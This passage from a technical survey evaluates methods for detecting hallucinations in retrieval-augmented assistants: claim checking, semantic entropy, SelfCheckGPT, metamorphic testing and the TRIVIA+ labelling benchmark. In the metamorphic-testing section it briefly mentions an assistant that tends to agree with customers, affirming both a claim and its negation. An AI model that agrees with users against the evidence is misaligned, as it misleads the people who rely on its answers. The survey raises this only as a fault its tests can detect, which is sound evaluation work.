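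If the four supported claims score 0.9 each and the label claim scores 0.1, the geometric mean is (0.9⁴ × 0.1)^(1/5), or about 0.58. HallDetect flags only answers with a mean below 0.5, so this one passes. It would fail if the label claim scored −0.01. Claims the source doesn't mention tend to score near zero, so a small difference in one score can decide whether an answer passes. On news summaries, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of hallucinated answers, but only 58% to 64% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

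Other researchers have reached different conclusions about strict rules. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a rule that treats a compound claim as refuted if any part is refuted, because a majority vote can hide a contradiction. *DecMetrics* (2025) found that requiring support for every part slightly reduced accuracy, and attributed this to inessential parts that were hard to verify.

Averages make sense for comparing two versions of an assistant, while a strict rule is better for deciding whether a customer should see a particular answer. The shop could apply the strict rule only to claims that customers act on, such as deadlines, prices and conditions. (What happens next also varies. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for instance, sends claims with a support probability below 0.50 to a repair step.)

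### How small errors accumulate

Strict rules magnify the checker's mistakes. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 3% of sound claims and its errors are independent. The chance that it accepts all the claims in a sound answer is 0.97 multiplied by itself once per claim:

- With 5 claims, it wrongly flags 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14% of sound answers.
- With 20 claims, it wrongly flags 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

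Answers with twenty claims are not unusual. The biographies in the FActScore study averaged only 110 to 155 words and contained 26 to 41 facts. To wrongly flag no more than 5% of sound twenty-claim answers, the checker could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of sound claims.

In practice, a checker's errors are rarely independent. If one badly split sentence causes three false alarms, all three fall on the same answer, so fewer answers are affected than if the errors were independent. If the errors always occurred together, the checker would flag only 3% of sound answers. A team should therefore measure the false alarm rate on whole answers instead of calculating it from the per-claim rate.

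The same effect can make a detector look better at finding hallucinations than it is. Suppose 100 answers each contain 19 sound claims and one unsupported claim. A checker that catches 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 3% of sound ones would flag about 81 of the answers, but in about 14 of those it would have flagged only sound claims. Its recall for whole answers would be 81%, even though it missed a third of the unsupported claims.

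One remedy, used by Hobbs and Hinson, is to count evidence against a claim only when two models find it. Two independent checkers with 3% error rates would both be wrong on 0.09% of sound claims, which would reduce false alarms on twenty-claim answers to about 2%. In practice the benefit was much smaller. The combined system accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than the strictest of the three models did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

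### Where claim checking fails

Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. Oukelmoun and colleagues name lost references as HallDetect's main bottleneck, because a pronoun separated from the name it stands for can produce a false contradiction. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) got its best splits by restoring references first. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting too little is also a problem, because a checker may accept a compound claim when the evidence supports only part of it.

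Splitting a claim into parts can make checking much less accurate. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, divided claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and checked each part separately. On FEVER, a set of short claims about Wikipedia, this reduced one model's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Across the cases where splitting reduced accuracy, checking the evidence again against the full claim recovered about half of the loss.

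*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting a claim into parts helps only if each part comes with its own evidence. When a model was given hand-picked evidence and the correct verdict for each part of a rumour, its F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.63. With the same evidence but no verdicts, F1 was 0.55. Good evidence alone was therefore not enough, and in practice a checker has to produce the verdicts itself.

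RT4CHART has a second round because evidence can be spread over several passages. This round raised recall on RAGTruth++ from 0.655 to 0.718 with almost no loss of precision, but left F1 unchanged on RAGTruth-Enhance. Combining passages also creates a risk that Dey and Collomosse call patchwork. Suppose one page allows 30 days for returning unwanted clothes and another promises free labels for faulty goods. The answer "You can return an unwanted jacket within 30 days with a free label" could pass if a checker tests its halves separately. The remedy is again to check the whole sentence against both pages.

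Negation is hard for any method that relies on similar wording, because sentences like "You can return sale items" and "You cannot return sale items" share nearly every word. Entailment models are better suited to catching the difference because their training includes contradictions, but this only works if the "not" is kept when the answer is split into claims. A team can test its checker with pairs of sentences like these.

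Numbers cause a related problem. In one RAGTruth example, the source reports that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Hobbs and Hinson added a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. A simple comparison would miss this error because both 100 and 5 appear in the source, so the checker also has to compare what each number counts.

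*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking the names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer. The method finds the best evidence for each one and scores how well the wording, meaning and numbers match. It then removes the strongest evidence or changes details such as punctuation to see whether the match holds. The researchers use these scores to train a model that marks unsupported items.

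They report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random sound one. With Llama-2-13B, their method averaged 87.6% over three datasets, against 84.2% for the next best method and 76.9% for Ragas. This kind of check is well suited to catching invented names and dates. It is probably weaker when the items are right but the relation between them is wrong, as in "the shop pays for the label" when the customer pays.

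Reasonable inferences are harder to check. An answer may say that a customer who bought a jacket three weeks ago is still within 30 days of delivery, but the returns page doesn't mention this customer. The checker therefore needs the question as well as the page, and RT4CHART supplies it. An answer can also go too far and treat a tentative statement as settled. One source discussed whether a fraternity could sue a magazine for defamation, and the answer stated as fact that the fraternity could not show financial harm. Yu and colleagues put 17.5% of the hallucinated passages they added to RAGTruth in this category, and they acknowledge that RT4CHART can miss such changes in certainty. No reliable automatic fix exists yet, so a team has to write down which inferences it allows and test its checker on examples.

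Like any faithfulness test, claim checking passes an answer that repeats a wrong source. Conflicting sources can also cause false alarms. When the context includes both the old 60-day page and the new 30-day page, the correct claim "You have 30 days" agrees with one and contradicts the other. RT4CHART's first round would label it contradicted, and the second round might not correct this, because the judge has no rule for choosing between the pages. The shop can avoid these false alarms by removing outdated pages from the index, or by giving the checker each page's date and a rule that the newer page takes priority.

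## Asking again and changing the question: tests without a reference answer

Claim checking needs a text to check against. An assistant that answers general questions may not have one, and a team with thousands of new test questions rarely has a correct answer for each. Some tests compare a model's answers with each other instead. The tester asks the same question several times, or changes the question or the documents and checks whether the answer changes as it should.

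### Ten answers to one question

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known way of asking again. The method is meant to detect "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so the model can by chance give a different answer to the same question. For example, when asked about the target of the drug Sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers "KRAS G12C" and sometimes incorrectly answers "KRAS G12D".

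The method has three steps:

1. **Sample.** Ask the model the same question ten times with the usual randomness.
2. **Group.** Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. "You have 30 days" and "The limit is 30 days" go together, although the wording differs. An LLM or a smaller entailment model makes these decisions.
3. **Measure the spread.** Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is low when most answers share one meaning and high when they are scattered.

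If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and ln is the natural logarithm, the semantic entropy is:

SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Suppose five of the refund assistant's ten answers give 30 days, three give 60 days and two give 90 days. Then SE = −(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). If all ten agree, SE = −1 × ln 1 = 0. If all ten differ, SE = ln 10, or about 2.30.

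This version counts answers, so it works with any model that returns text. The main version in the paper weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but the two performed about equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and school arithmetic. For each question, they sampled ten answers to calculate the entropy and one more, with very little randomness, to grade as right or wrong. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one 79% of the time. Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, scored 0.691, and asking the model to judge its own answer scored 0.698.

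Long answers need an extra step because two correct answers can cover different facts. If a model writes a biography twice, one version may cover the person's family and the other their career. The researchers therefore extracted 150 claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4, had an LLM write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to GPT-4 three more times. This again worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

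The grouping step can cause false alarms. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method formed two groups and flagged a correct answer.

A larger limitation for RAG applications is that the researchers removed the passages containing the answers from some of the datasets, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. The results therefore show how well semantic entropy finds errors when a model answers from memory, which is a different task from finding claims that a retrieved passage doesn't support.

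### SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used the same idea a year earlier in *SelfCheckGPT*. They reasoned that a model that has seen many texts about Lionel Messi will complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer" nearly every time. For "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so repeated answers will differ.

Semantic entropy gives one score to a question, while SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of a single answer. SelfCheckGPT generates 20 more answers to the same question and, in its prompt-based version, asks an LLM whether each one supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average.

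Of the ten refund answers, five support "You have 30 days", so the score is 0.5 if the customer received that answer. Only two support "You have 90 days", so the score for that answer is 0.8. The semantic entropy is 1.03 whichever answer the customer received.

A score for each sentence is more useful to someone correcting an answer, but it takes more computation: a five-sentence answer needs 20 extra answers and 100 judgments. Manakul and colleagues also describe four versions that replace the LLM judge with other comparisons, such as an entailment model or a count of how often the same words recur.

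### Ten identical wrong answers

If the refund assistant answers "You have 90 days" all ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, and SelfCheckGPT also scores the sentence 0. Both scores would be the same if the assistant had correctly answered "You have 30 days" ten times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception.

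Later research suggests that consistent errors are common. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model produced exactly the same text in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, grouped answers by meaning and found that for 40% of 790 questions, all the answers fell into one group. On those questions, methods based on repeated sampling did no better than chance. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant seems partly responsible, since a raw version of one model produced a single group only 1.0% of the time.

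In the most recent test, which used newer models, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tried 13 detection methods on seven datasets (*From Tokens to Semantics*, 2026). When a question led to a hallucination, its sampled answers all fell into one group between 39% of the time (on a set of ambiguous questions) and 99% of the time (on summaries of financial texts). With GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

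These figures probably make semantic entropy look worse than it is. Farquhar and colleagues grouped answers by entailment, but Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough. Two answers that differ only in a year or an amount can produce nearly identical lists, although neither answer entails the other. On the financial summaries, a variant that used the degree of similarity instead of groups scored 0.75, while the standard method scored 0.49, so the answers must have differed in ways that the grouping missed. A team that uses semantic entropy for prices or deadlines should check that its grouping step separates "30 days" from "90 days".

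Some companies' APIs also return the probability of each token, which can reveal uncertainty even when the answers agree. In Pawar and colleagues' study, a score based on these probabilities reached an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.81 with GPT-5.4, and it missed many consistent errors. Among questions where the model hallucinated and its answers all fell into one group, between 21% and 56%, depending on the dataset, scored as more certain than a typical correctly answered question.

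More randomness doesn't reliably help. *HACK* (2025) reports confident hallucinations at both randomness settings it compared, though more often at the lower one. When Pawar and colleagues raised the randomness, a classifier that combined several signals improved on one dataset and fell below chance on another.

Answers can also disagree harmlessly when the question is ambiguous. One of the ambiguous questions is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. In the refund shop, "Can I return this?" might get different answers because the customer didn't specify the item. The assistant should ask which item the customer means, but the different answers don't show that it made anything up.

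A detector's good AUROC may reflect how the answers were graded or how long they were. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that many published results depended on grading answers by their overlap in wording with a reference, and that detectors performed much worse when an LLM graded the answers for factual accuracy. In some cases, answer length predicted errors as well as a complex detector did. A team should therefore compare any detector with answer length before generating ten extra answers per question. The team also needs some labelled answers to set the score that triggers an alarm, so these methods still require some human judgment.

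### Changing the question

Metamorphic testing is a technique for testing programs whose correct output nobody knows. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998, according to Terragni. The tester writes a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For a program that squares numbers, one relation is that x and −x must give the same result. If the program returns 49 for 7 and 48 for −7, the tester can tell it has a fault without knowing the square of 7.

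Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a relation as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ is the original input, x₂ is the changed input and f is the system under test. If the relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, such as "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁", then the relation Rₒ must hold between the outputs, such as "the answers mean the same thing". The test fails when Rᵢ holds and Rₒ doesn't.

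The refund shop could use these three:

| Relation | Original | Changed version | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased question | "Can I return a jacket after three weeks?" | "Is three weeks too late to return a jacket?" | The same meaning |
| Negated claim | "True or false: customers can return a jacket after three weeks." | "True or false: customers cannot return a jacket after three weeks." | Opposite verdicts |
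| Irrelevant added document | The jacket question, with the usual documents | The same question, after adding a page about gift cards | The same meaning |

Suppose the assistant answers the first question with "Yes, you have 30 days from delivery" and its paraphrase with "No, you have 30 days from delivery." The test passes, because both answers mean that the customer can return the jacket. A program that compared only the first words would report a failure, so the comparison has to take each question into account.

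Now suppose the new page states that gift cards are valid for 90 days. Before the shop adds the page, the assistant answers "You have 30 days to return the jacket", and afterwards it answers "You have 90 days." The assistant fails this test, because a rule about gift cards should not affect the time limit for jackets. The negated claim can reveal a different weakness, because an assistant that tends to agree with customers may answer "true" to both the claim and its negation.

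A model that repeats the same falsehood can still pass a test that only checks whether its answers are consistent. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a review of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), names this as a basic limitation of such tests. Some of the tools it describes address the problem by using an outside source. Drowzee takes facts from a knowledge base and derives new questions from them by logical rules, so the expected answers are known. MetaRAG splits a RAG answer into facts and rewrites each one with synonyms and with antonyms. The retrieved passages should support the synonym version and contradict the antonym version, so the method tests the checker as well as the claims.

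### How many failures are real

Cho and colleagues ran the largest study of metamorphic tests on LLMs. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers, programmed 36 of them, and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, three models that are now well behind the best. On average, 18% of tests failed, and the failure rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

To find out how many failures were real faults, the researchers read a sample of 937 (the paper also gives the figure as 967). The detailed results show that 62% were true positives, defined as faulty behaviour according to human judgment, so around 38% were false alarms. Terragni's later column also gives a true positive rate of about 62%. The paper's introduction is ambiguous because it reports "an average true positive (FP) rate of around 60%", and FP normally stands for false positive.

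The sample included three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, so combinations with few failures counted as much as those with many. The share of real faults among all the failures could be higher or lower than in the sample.

Most false alarms came from a bad change to the input. One relation adds a spelling mistake that shouldn't change the answer, but in a question about the capital of Chile it turned "capital" into "apitpul", which may have changed the question. Others came from the program that compared the answers. In question answering, 31% of false alarms occurred because this program treated "unknown" and a similar reply as different answers. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the software used in the study, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A team should therefore read some failures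 from each relation and drop the relations that mostly produce false alarms.

Random variation between runs can also make a test fail. The researchers reran 99,099 failed tests nine times each. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and about 38% failed in five or fewer. The change to the input may not have caused these less stable failures, so it makes sense to run the original question the same number of times and see how often its answers disagree with each other.

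The study used datasets with known answers, so it also shows what metamorphic tests miss. For question answering, the tests divided like this:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Metamorphic test passed** | 67% | 21% |
| **Metamorphic test failed** | 9% | 3% |

The original answer was wrong in 24% of tests, and the metamorphic test failed in only an eighth of those. In most of the other cases, the model probably gave a similar wrong answer both times. The method's main contribution is the 9% in the bottom left, where the original answer matched the key but the answer changed when the input did. An ordinary test would have missed these cases. Some of them are false alarms, and the answer key doesn't allow for every correct wording, so the percentages are approximate.

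### Changing the documents

In a RAG application, the documents change more often than the model. For *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) wrote 11 programs that alter the documents or the search and check whether the alteration affects the answer as it should. Some add typing errors, unrelated sentences or code fragments. Others split the documents in different places, switch the embedding model or retrieve more passages. One adds a statement that contradicts the correct answer.

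If a change to the input leaves the necessary evidence intact, the answer should keep its meaning. If the change alters the evidence, the model should revise its answer to match, mention the conflict or decline to answer. An LLM judge decides which of these two relations applies to each change, because adding a few unrelated sentences is harmless but adding many can make the evidence hard to find.

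The researchers took 300 questions from each of five datasets. Four contain financial reports, and the fifth, RepLiQA, contains invented stories about people and places that no model could have seen in training. They used only questions that GPT-5-mini, in all ten trials, answered correctly with the documents and incorrectly without them. This made it likely that the answers came from the documents and that later changes weren't random variation. Where possible, they altered the text both before indexing, which tests the whole pipeline, and after retrieval, which tests only the model.

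Across 28,500 tests, the average failure rate was between 4.9% and 10.2%, depending on the dataset and the stage. Contradictory statements caused the most failures, up to 27.6%. Changes made before indexing and changes made after retrieval mostly caused failures on different questions, so testing only one stage would have missed many faults.

In one RepLiQA story, a woman named Emily trains for a marathon. When asked about a significant obstacle she faced, the system correctly answered "a minor ankle sprain". The researchers then split the document into passages at different points, without changing the text. The system retrieved a different passage and answered that the obstacle was balancing a full-time job with her running schedule.

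Kim and colleagues compared their tests with four scores from Ragas, which evaluate one answer at a time. A score below 0.3 counted as a detected fault. On RepLiQA, the metamorphic tests and two of these scores performed as follows:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic tests | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.927 |
| Ragas context recall | 0.514 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| Ragas faithfulness | 0.379 | 0.575 | 0.456 |

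The metamorphic tests found faults that all four Ragas scores missed. The marathon answer suggests why. If the newly retrieved passage mentioned Emily's job, the answer was faithful to its context, so its faithfulness score should not have been low. The fault shows up only when the answer is compared with the earlier one.

The metamorphic tests had an F1 of 1.000 on the four financial datasets, but this was almost inevitable because Kim and colleagues had already removed every question with a wrong original answer. After a harmless change to a question, differing from the original answer was therefore nearly the same as being wrong, and exactly the same when the answer was a single number. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. A team testing its own application usually doesn't know which original answers are correct, so it should expect to miss faults that are present both before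 and after the change, as Cho and colleagues' tests did.

The judge's reliability is also somewhat uncertain. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its decisions on RepLiQA and agreed with 93% to 95% of them. Only 4% of the sample were failures, so the check is good evidence that the judge recognises a pass but weak evidence that its failure verdicts are correct.

Finding a fault was easier than fixing it. Retrieving more passages, using a stronger model or reranking the evidence fixed 43.1% of the faults, counting a fault as fixed if any one of these methods worked. On RepLiQA, the figure was only 10.2%.

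### What a violation proves

A metamorphic test fails when its two results violate the expected relation between them. If the relation is valid and the comparison is correct, the application has a fault. The test doesn't show which answer is wrong, and both may be. For example, if the limit is 30 days, an assistant that answers 60 days to one wording of a question and 90 days to another is wrong both times.

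The tester can't assume that the answer to the unusual wording is wrong, or that the more informative answer is right. In an example from *LLMORPH*, the question is which geological features glaciers form. According to the source text, a glacier forms in an area called a cirque. GPT-4o first answered "unknown", but answered "cirque" after the researchers added random spaces to the input. The first answer was correct, because the text describes where glaciers form and doesn't mention what they create.

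"Cirque" was a hallucination, but many other violations are not. The marathon answer looks like a retrieval miss. In another of Kim and colleagues' tests, adding one unrelated sentence made the system reply that it could not answer from the context. That reply was a fault, because the evidence was still there, but it was not a hallucination, because it made no unsupported claim. In a third test, the researchers added a contradictory statement about a yoga studio's new classes, and the system repeated its original answer. It should have mentioned the conflict, but the original text still supported its answer.

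To find the cause, the tester can start by comparing the passages in the two traces. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separately measures whether, when somebody rephrases a question, the search returns the same documents, the model gives the same answer from fixed documents, and the whole system gives the same answer. Holding the documents fixed separates search faults from generation faults. Whether the fault is in search or generation, the tester still has to check each answer against its own context to see whether it contains a hallucination.

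Metamorphic tests are also useful when nobody investigates each failure. Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations chosen for the application, running them whenever the model or prompt changes, and watching the failure rate. False alarms matter less here, as long as their rate stays about the same.

Changing a fact in the documents can also expose some of the consistent errors that repeated questions miss. Suppose the refund assistant always answers "90 days", however the question is worded. The shop can make a test copy of its documents, replace "30 days" with "14 days" everywhere, and ask again. If the assistant still answers "90 days", its answer doesn't depend on the returns page. Replacing the old limit is better than adding a second one because it leaves only one right answer. The test won't catch a model that misreads the page the same way each time. For instance, if the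 model always wrongly adds a free return label, its answer would still change from 30 days to 14.

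## How far detectors agree with people: the TRIVIA+ benchmark

Researchers score a detector by comparing its output with labels, so errors in the labels distort the score. If people overlook an invented claim, a detector that finds it is scored as raising a false alarm. If a language model wrote the labels, a detector built on a similar model can score much higher than it should. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, presented TRIVIA+, a benchmark of RAG answers, in May 2026. It is useful because they describe their labelling in detail and measure how bad labels affect the scores.

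### Choosing and labelling 3,224 answers

The questions come from five public datasets. They cover trivia, web searches, Wikipedia and medical papers on COVID, and one dataset, DROP, tests reasoning about the facts in a paragraph. Each question comes with a source text. Half of these texts have fewer than about 2,800 characters, but the longest has 94,000.

Most answers contain no hallucination, so annotators reading a random sample would spend most of their time on sound answers. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for likely failures first. They gave the questions to a commercial model released in 2024, which they can't name for legal reasons, and compared each answer with the reference answer using ROUGE, a measure of how many words two texts share. They kept the questions whose answers scored below 0.1, then gave the same questions to two open models, Gemma-7b and Mixtral 8x7B. The commercial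 model hallucinated in 18% of its answers, and the open models in 41% and 43%.

This filter probably leaves out subtle errors. If the reference is "30 days from delivery", the answer "90 days from delivery" shares three of its four words and scores 0.75, so the filter would drop the question. The researchers acknowledge the risk and report that detectors did about equally well in two ranges of ROUGE scores, but both ranges are below 0.1, so the check can't show how detectors handle a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one. Also, about 60% of the hallucinated answers come from a single dataset, DROP.

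Eighteen annotators labelled each sentence Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned, or Supplementary. They used Supplementary for sentences with no bearing on the question, such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article".

Two people labelled each sentence in the first third of the data. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, a final two voted. The researchers then used a statistical model to find the least reliable annotators, removed them, and had three people label each of the remaining answers.

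At the end of their training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If three people are each right 77% of the time, independently, on a two-way choice, their majority is right about 87% of the time (0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23). The majority's real accuracy could be lower, because people tend to get the same difficult sentences wrong, or higher, because the weakest annotators had left. On answers with three votes, agreement was 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two people.

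Errors in the final labels limit the score any detector can get. Suppose 350 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. A perfect detector flags all 350 hallucinated answers, but only 315 of them are labeled as hallucinated, along with 65 sound answers. Its F1 would be 2 × 315 ÷ (350 + 380), or about 0.86.

### A judge, a fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT

Chen and colleagues tested three main kinds of detector. The simplest is an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which receives the source text, the question and the answer, which isn't split into claims. The prompt tells the judge to count any claim the source doesn't support as a hallucination, but to allow direct inferences. The judge reasons step by step before giving a verdict. A "few-shot" version adds three examples that the judge had got wrong. For a third version, they ran the few-shot prompt through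 Anthropic's tool for improving prompts.

A fine-tuned classifier learns from labelled answers instead of instructions. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on answers labelled as hallucinated or sound. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The classifier outputs a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer is flagged as hallucinated.

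The third kind is SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers to the same question. The table gives the F1 of each detector on four sets of answers. Dolly is a small set of answers from seven models. The last row gives the F1 of a baseline that flags every answer, calculated from the share of hallucinated answers in each set.

| Detector | HaluEval (generated) | RAGTruth (natural) | Dolly (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
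|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| Few-shot judge | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| Judge with improved prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.996 | 0.671 | Not tested | 0.663 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.664 | 0.614 |
| Flag everything | 0.67 | 0.31 | about 0.6 | 0.52 |

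The plain judge scores highest on TRIVIA+, but only narrowly. The test set has 645 answers, about 224 of them hallucinated, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be chance. The researchers also used the test answers to choose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model, which gave these detectors an advantage they wouldn't have in live use.

The judge's F1 of 0.694 reflects a recall of 82% and a precision of 60%, so it missed almost one in five hallucinated answers, and four in ten of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated. The extra examples made almost no difference. The "improved" prompt made the judge worse on RAGTruth, where it caught 96% of hallucinated answers, but only 37% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

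The judge caught 83% of the contradicted answers and 74% of those whose worst label was Not Mentioned. That difference could also be chance, because the second group had only 27 answers, judging by the percentages. So TRIVIA+ is a poor guide to how well a detector would catch inventions like the refund assistant's free label.

### Why generated hallucinations are easier to find

The fine-tuned model's F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. HaluEval's hallucinations came from prompting ChatGPT to write wrong answers, and a model following that instruction seems to write in a recognisable way. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by similarity of meaning, HaluEval's hallucinations formed a separate group, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with the sound answers.

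Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) provide further evidence in *PARALLAX*. Their control, which only measures how similar an answer's wording is to the reference, separated HaluEval's hallucinated and sound answers with an AUROC of 0.98. A real detector wouldn't have the reference, so this result alone doesn't show that other detectors used the same shortcut. Their second test is more convincing. A detector of their own scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers, but 0.62 when a model answered the same questions freely.

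*A New Standard for Evaluating Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, from the AI company Arize, describes a set of 72,155 samples and reports the opposite. Generated hallucinations were far harder to detect than natural ones. Both findings can be right, because the difficulty depends heavily on the instructions given to the model that generates the errors. A model told to write a wrong answer may produce an obvious error, while one told to change a single relation in a correct answer could produce errors that are very hard to see. A team that plants errors to test its detector should therefore also test it on errors that its own application made.

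### Longer texts, or fewer hallucinations?

Every detector did worse on source texts over 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000. F1 fell from 0.712 to 0.621 for the judge, from 0.725 to 0.504 for the fine-tuned model, and from 0.739 to 0.508 for SelfCheckGPT with Claude.

Length may not be the cause of the judge's lower F1 on long texts. Of the answers from long texts, 28% were hallucinated, compared with 40% of those from short ones. F1 drops when hallucinations are rarer, even if a detector is just as good at telling hallucinated answers from the others. With the judge's overall recall of 82% and specificity of 71%, the difference in rates alone would lower F1 from about 0.73 to 0.64, which is almost exactly the size of the observed drop.

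The other two detectors' scores fell more than twice as far, so they probably do have trouble with long texts. The researchers left out the longest 16% of the fine-tuned model's training examples, so it had little chance to learn from long texts. Five retrieved passages from a contract or a medical guideline often exceed 1,000 characters, though a refund policy may fit within that length.

### When a language model writes the labels

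Human labels are expensive, so many teams ask an LLM for them. Chen and colleagues tried this on TRIVIA+, and the LLM's labels matched people's on 74.9% of the answers. They then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels:

| Detector | F1, people's labels | F1, LLM's labels | Accuracy, people's labels | Accuracy, LLM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot judge | 0.692 | 0.929 | 74% | 93% |
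| Judge with improved prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 72% | 91% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 76% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.663 | 0.708 | 73% | 69% |

The few-shot judge agreed with people on 74 out of every 100 answers (second column) and with the LLM on 93 (third column), but the judge itself was no better in the third column. The LLM labelled the answers using the plain judge's prompt, and its accuracy is the same as the plain judge's, so the labels are apparently the plain judge's verdicts. The few-shot judge is nearly the same detector with three examples added, and it makes nearly the same mistakes. When both judges made the same mistake, the evaluation against the LLM's labels counted it as a success.

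This inflation didn't extend to the other two detectors' accuracy, which fell even though their F1 rose. The LLM marked about 47% of the answers as hallucinated, while people marked 35%, and a higher share of answers labeled hallucinated tends by itself to raise F1.

Random label errors, by contrast, lower a detector's score. Flipping 15% of the human labels at random reduced the plain judge's F1 from 0.694 to 0.609. When a team interprets a detector's score, whether the detector shares the labels' errors therefore matters more than how many errors the labels contain.

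Bad labels did less harm in training than in testing. The fine-tuned model scored an F1 of 0.663 on clean test labels when trained on people's labels and 0.643 when trained on the LLM's. If a team can afford only a few hundred human labels, it makes sense to use them for the test set.

### Labels from word counts, and errors that people missed

*The Illusion of Progress* criticised the practice of marking answers as hallucinated when they share too few words with a reference. It compared labels based on ROUGE, which measures this overlap, with people's labels on 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinated were wrong, against 74% of those the LLM judge marked.

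ROUGE's labels favoured detectors that respond to answer length. A long answer contains many words that the reference lacks, so ROUGE tends to mark it as hallucinated even when it is correct. When the researchers repeated the same content several times in each answer, one detector's AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964. The AUROC of perplexity, a score based on the probability the model assigned to its own words, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 in the worst case when the LLM judge's labels replaced ROUGE's. (The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the lower number. The drop is 31% of the original score.) The study also counted refusals as hallucinations, which a RAG team should not do if it wants its assistant to abstain.

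*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that older automatic measures agreed poorly with people and with each other. One classifier, trained on dialogue, matched human labels fairly well on similar dialogues, scoring 0.74 to 0.83. On two parts of HaluEval it scored 0.49 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Some measures did well on two datasets only because they marked every answer as hallucinated and most were. A GPT-4 judge had the best average score, 0.74.

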